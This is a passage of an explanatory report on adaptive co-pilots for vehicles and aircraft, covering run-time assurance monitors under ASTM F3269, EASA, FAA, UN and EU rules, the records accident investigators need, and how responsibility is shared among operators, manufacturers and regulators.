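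Terrain maps offer a partial precedent for handling operator profiles, because both are data that approved software relies on. LeClair and colleagues propose a certification plan for automatic ground collision avoidance that includes controls on digital databases, since a badly managed map can undermine approved software. Surveyors can check a map against the ground, but often only the operator can say whether a profile is right.

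For cars and aircraft, a mixture of the second and third arrangements is probably the most sensible choice at present. The profile could change freely within a range the manufacturer has tested, and widening that range would need a review. Unrestricted learning is easiest to defend where a mistake does little harm, though even Shimano's bicycle gearshift has hard limits. Where a mistake could do more harm, unrestricted learning needs a separate safeguard.

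### How run-time assurance works

The best-developed safeguard is run-time assurance, in which a simpler, verified monitor watches a complex controller and replaces its commands when they would leave safe limits. The main standard is F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the American standards organisation ASTM. According to NASA, ASTM formed the working group to capture an approach that NASA had developed. The standard is mainly for drones, though it may also apply to aircraft with pilots.

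NASA's collision avoidance software for light aircraft, which Hook and colleagues tested, is an example of the design. The software itself is fixed. The process has six steps:

1. **The complex controller flies the aircraft.** This can be a learning autopilot or anything else that hasn't passed the usual checks. In NASA's system it is usually the pilot. ASTM classes a pilot as an "unassured function" here, because a licence doesn't rule out disorientation or incapacity.
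2. **An input manager checks the data.** It rejects impossible values, such as a compass heading above 360 degrees, and compares independent measurements with each other.
3. **The monitor looks for danger.** NASA's version compares its three predicted recoveries with a terrain map.
4. **The switch changes the source of commands.** NASA's version waits until the last safe recovery is about to run out, and then flies it.
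5. **The verified fallback takes over.** In NASA's design, the aircraft pulls up, trades speed for height and then settles into a steady climb.
6. **The monitor returns control** once the aircraft is back within its normal limits. Designers should prevent rapid switching back and forth.

F3269 requires exactly one command source at any moment, so the switch trades control between sources and never blends their commands. A co-pilot that blends commands could still use the design if the blended command counted as the complex controller's output. The monitor would then check the blended command, which is necessary because two commands that are safe separately can be dangerous when combined.

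The monitor must act before the aircraft reaches the true limit. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 10 m/s towards its minimum height. Detecting the problem and switching takes 0.5 seconds, and the fallback then slows the descent by 3 m/s every second. The aircraft loses

10 × 0.5 + 10²/(2 × 3) = 21.7 m

before it levels off. At 20 m/s, it loses 76.7 m. A fixed margin of 30 m is therefore enough in the first case and far too small in the second. If a learning autopilot comes to prefer steeper descents, the margin has to grow with the rate of descent. ASTM allows such moving thresholds, as long as designers settle in advance how the system calculates them.

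Run-time assurance also works only where at least one monitor and at least one fallback both work. If the monitor is reliable between 50 and 150 knots and the fallback between 65 and 170, the aircraft is protected only between 65 and 150. If a profile gradually led the aircraft to fly at 60 knots, it would be unprotected, so the designer has to limit the learning to the protected range as well.

The approach doesn't make certification easy. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that the monitor, switch and fallback must meet the assurance level that the complex controller's task would normally require. If a failure could be catastrophic, all three need the highest level. But they can be much simpler than the complex controller, and they can stay the same while it changes. ASTM wants manufacturers to be able to upgrade the complex controller after certification with little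 change to the approval. The same reasoning could extend to a controller that upgrades itself.

Nagarajan and colleagues describe an autopilot of this kind, which learns in flight to improve its flying. If it attempts something unsafe, the monitor hands control to a verified fallback. The pilot is a second backup and can disconnect the autopilot or take the controls. The autopilot is a design example, not a certified product, but it shows how an authority might eventually accept a system that keeps learning in use.

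Tests of NASA's software on recorded flights showed that a monitor can also be too active. ASTM advises designers to set an acceptable false-alarm rate and warns against using run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed controller.

### What a safety monitor can't judge

A monitor of this kind can keep a machine inside physical limits, but it can't detect whether a safe manoeuvre is the one the operator wanted. Suppose a driver who usually takes the second motorway exit wants to take the first today, but the co-pilot holds the car in its lane. The speed, lane position and distance to other cars are all within limits, so the monitor does not intervene, and the co-pilot makes the driver miss the exit.

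A second monitor that checks whether the car is doing what the driver wants would need something reliable to compare the car's behaviour with. F3269 requires monitors to use only checked data, and a learned profile is a guess about the driver. As with emergency overrides, the driver's current input is better evidence of what they want.

An adaptive co-pilot that can override its operator would also put the operator in two conflicting roles on the same flight. In ASTM's ground-collision example, the pilot is the fallible party whom the system may have to replace, while in the learning-autopilot example, the pilot is the backup when the software fails. When the operator and co-pilot disagree and both commands are physically safe, the architecture doesn't specify which to follow. The designer has to decide, and for ordinary preferences the operator's command should prevail.

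*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites a review that similarly found that, for certification in general, formal verification, run-time monitoring and restrictions on a system's architecture each meet only some of the objectives, and no single method is enough at every level of risk.

### The rules for aircraft

EASA classifies AI systems by how much authority they have. At Level 0, the AI processes information without a direct user or any link to a decision. At Level 1, it assists a person who makes the decisions and carries them out. At Level 2, it can choose and carry out actions itself, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3, it acts with little or no human involvement in real time.

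Most adaptive co-pilots for aircraft would fall under Level 2. A system that could block a pilot's attempt to cancel its action would not fit Level 2 and might count as Level 3, even with a pilot on board.

In its 2024 guidance, EASA also limits how critical an AI component may be. Assurance levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to D, for those with less serious consequences. For now, the agency will accept models trained on labelled examples only below level B, and models that find patterns in unlabelled data only at level D. A co-pilot that managed displays might qualify, but one with full authority over the flight controls probably wouldn't.

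In 2026 EASA began moving from general principles to requirements for particular parts of aviation. Its first regulatory proposal, from November 2025, sets general standards for Levels 1 and 2. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that comments had closed and the agency still had to respond to them. A second proposal will apply the standards to individual domains. Manufacturers can't yet treat either proposal as final law.

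In June 2026 EASA also published a draft of its next guidance, which it describes as adding Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. A developer can train a model this way in a simulator and freeze it before it flies, so the addition doesn't amount to permission to learn from a pilot in service. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post, reports that the draft would also allow a slightly lower assurance level for some systems shown to have a net safety benefit, but never for the most catastrophic failures.

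The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates learned AI, which does not change after training, from learning AI, which continues to change in operation. A simple algorithm that keeps updating one pilot's preferred climb rate is learning AI, whereas an autopilot with a neural network may be only learned AI. Engineers can test a learned system as a particular version, but a learning system needs some form of assurance that continues for as long as it learns. The roadmap sets out a plan for developing assurance methods and does not provide a route to approval for learning systems.

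### The rules for road vehicles

UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, covers systems that give a driver sustained help with both steering and speed. The driver remains responsible for the car. The system must check that the driver is still engaged and give stronger warnings if not. Manufacturers must monitor how their systems perform in use and report to the approval authority.

The regulation applies to cars, vans, buses and trucks, but not to motorcycles or bicycles, which an adaptive co-pilot might also control. A cruise control that learns only speeds, like Porsche's experimental one, would probably fall outside it too. The United States doesn't use the UN approval system, and manufacturers there certify their own vehicles.

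Another UN regulation, No. 156, requires manufacturers to manage software updates and to check whether an update affects an approved system. It defines an update as a package that upgrades the software, including changes to configuration parameters. A car that changes its own profile changes parameters without receiving a package, so the definition doesn't clearly cover those changes. Regulators could close this gap by requiring approval of the rule that changes the profile and the limits on those changes.

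### How far the EU AI Act reaches

Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. They must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. An adaptive co-pilot would meet all of these requirements poorly if operators could not see the profile it had built of them or easily disconnect it.

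But the article doesn't apply directly to most of the machines discussed here. For cars, motorcycles and aircraft, the Act works mainly through the laws that already govern them. It requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, into account when it writes new technical rules for AI safety components. Article 108 does this for aviation, and EASA presents its November 2025 proposal as a response to those requirements. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it doesn't cover fighter aircraft.

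For a car or an aircraft, the dates in the sector's own rules will therefore matter more than the Act's. As passed in 2024, the Act applied the high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026 to a list of sensitive uses and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The dates currently in force are in the Act's latest consolidated text.

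EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions. This is a better test of oversight than whether the human has a formal power to override. If a driver has a stop button but doesn't know that the car's behaviour changed last week, they have only part of the control that Article 14 describes.

### What an investigator needs

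After an accident, investigators have to reconstruct a system that may have existed in that form for only a day. They need at least five records:

- **The profile at the moment of the accident**, together with the software version.
- **The history of changes to the profile**, with the date and cause of each.
- **Both parties' inputs**, including what the system would have commanded by itself.
- **The arbitration weight**, which is each party's share of control at each moment.
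- **What the system displayed** or announced to the operator.

A steering example shows why the third and fourth are necessary. Suppose that, under blended control, the operator steers 4° left, the system steers 6° right and the system's share of control is 0.7. The result is 0.3 × (−4°) + 0.7 × 6° = 3° to the right. A recorder that stores only the final angle would show the same 3° if both had steered 3° right. Adding the operator's input reveals the disagreement, but not how it produced the final angle. The system could have steered 6° right with a 0.7 share of control, or 10° right with a 0.5 share. A 0.7 share might point to a fault in the arbitration rule, and a 10° command to a fault in the system's steering.

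Investigators need the change history because a profile may be within its approved range and still be wrong. If a car entered a bend at 80 km/h, they need to know whether the driver had repeatedly chosen that speed or the system had inferred it from one accidental press. They could then replay the approach with the factory settings. If the car takes the bend at 70 km/h in the replay, the profile probably contributed, though the replay can't show what the driver would have done in the slower car.

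Ordinary crash recorders in cars are poorly suited to this because they typically keep only a few seconds of basic data, such as speed and braking. Limited storage is no longer a good reason to keep so little, since ten signals recorded 100 times a second at four bytes each take up about 14 MB an hour. Camera images need far more space, but a system could keep them only around overrides and sudden interventions.

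In its 2024 guidance, EASA already asks for data to be recorded, both to monitor safety in service and to support accident investigations. Eding Yi goes further in the World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions, who gives AI the authority* (2026), proposing that aviation AI should record the information it received, the alternatives it considered and the reason for its choice, and that every handover should be recorded. A neural network may not have a reason that anyone can write down, so the raw inputs and the exact software are more dependable evidence than an explanation generated afterwards.

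The system should also stop learning as soon as it detects a serious accident. Otherwise it might treat the operator's emergency inputs as preferences and overwrite the profile that investigators need. Preserving the profile conflicts with privacy, because a detailed profile shows where a person drives and how often they speed. A reasonable compromise would be to let operators delete old data in normal use, but after a crash to preserve a sealed copy that investigators could open only with legal authority.

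### Who is responsible

The case for holding operators responsible is that they choose to use the system, can take control and have taught it much of what it does. The rules largely hold them responsible. EASA says the user of a Level 2 system remains accountable for the operation, and Regulation No. 171 leaves responsibility with the driver. Being responsible gives operators a good reason to pay attention, and it is fair when they ignore clear warnings or deliberately set a dangerous speed.

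Madeleine Clare Elish criticises this way of assigning blame in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human in a complex automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure over which they had limited control. This protects the reputation of the technology and the organisations behind it. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, in which people focused more on the operators' errors than on the design of the systems they were using.

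A later court case partly fits the argument. In 2018 an Uber test car, whose software did not adapt to its operator, killed a pedestrian in Arizona. US investigators found that the safety operator was distracted by a phone, but they also criticised how the company managed safety. Prosecutors didn't charge the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. The operator was at fault, so the blame wasn't simply misplaced, but no one else was held criminally responsible.

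Learning could make a moral crumple zone worse. After a crash at excessive speed, a manufacturer could present the driver's profile and argue that the car was only doing what the driver had taught it. Even if that is true, the manufacturer chose how the car would learn from the driver's behaviour. The driver may have pressed the accelerator once on an empty road, while the manufacturer decided that one press should change the car's speed on every later drive.

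The case for holding the manufacturer responsible is therefore stronger for learned behaviour than for ordinary driving decisions. The manufacturer chooses the learning rule, the limits and the display, and it can compare thousands of profiles. The EU's new Product Liability Directive supports this view for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. They can also order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if it refuses.

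Companies might avoid useful learning features if they are liable for everything customers teach the system. A manufacturer can limit this liability by restricting what the system learns and by asking the operator to confirm important changes. Both measures also improve safety, so the incentive seems mostly good.

Regulators are also partly responsible. If an authority approves a range of settings, it accepts that every profile within that range is safe enough. An accident with a permitted profile may therefore show that the range was wrong, even if neither the operator nor the manufacturer broke a rule. Yi argues that accountability should follow the whole chain of decisions, from the designer to the regulator and the human supervisor, but there is a risk that each party in a long chain will blame another.

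Yi also observes that someone can be formally responsible for an outcome they lacked the time, knowledge or tools to influence. This suggests that an operator should answer for a learned behaviour if they knew about it, could have changed it and had time to act. If the car never disclosed the change, or left the driver one second to respond, most of the responsibility should move to those who designed and approved the car. Courts can apply this test only if the car recorded what it displayed and when. The manufacturer usually controls those records, so investigators need access that doesn't depend on its cooperation.
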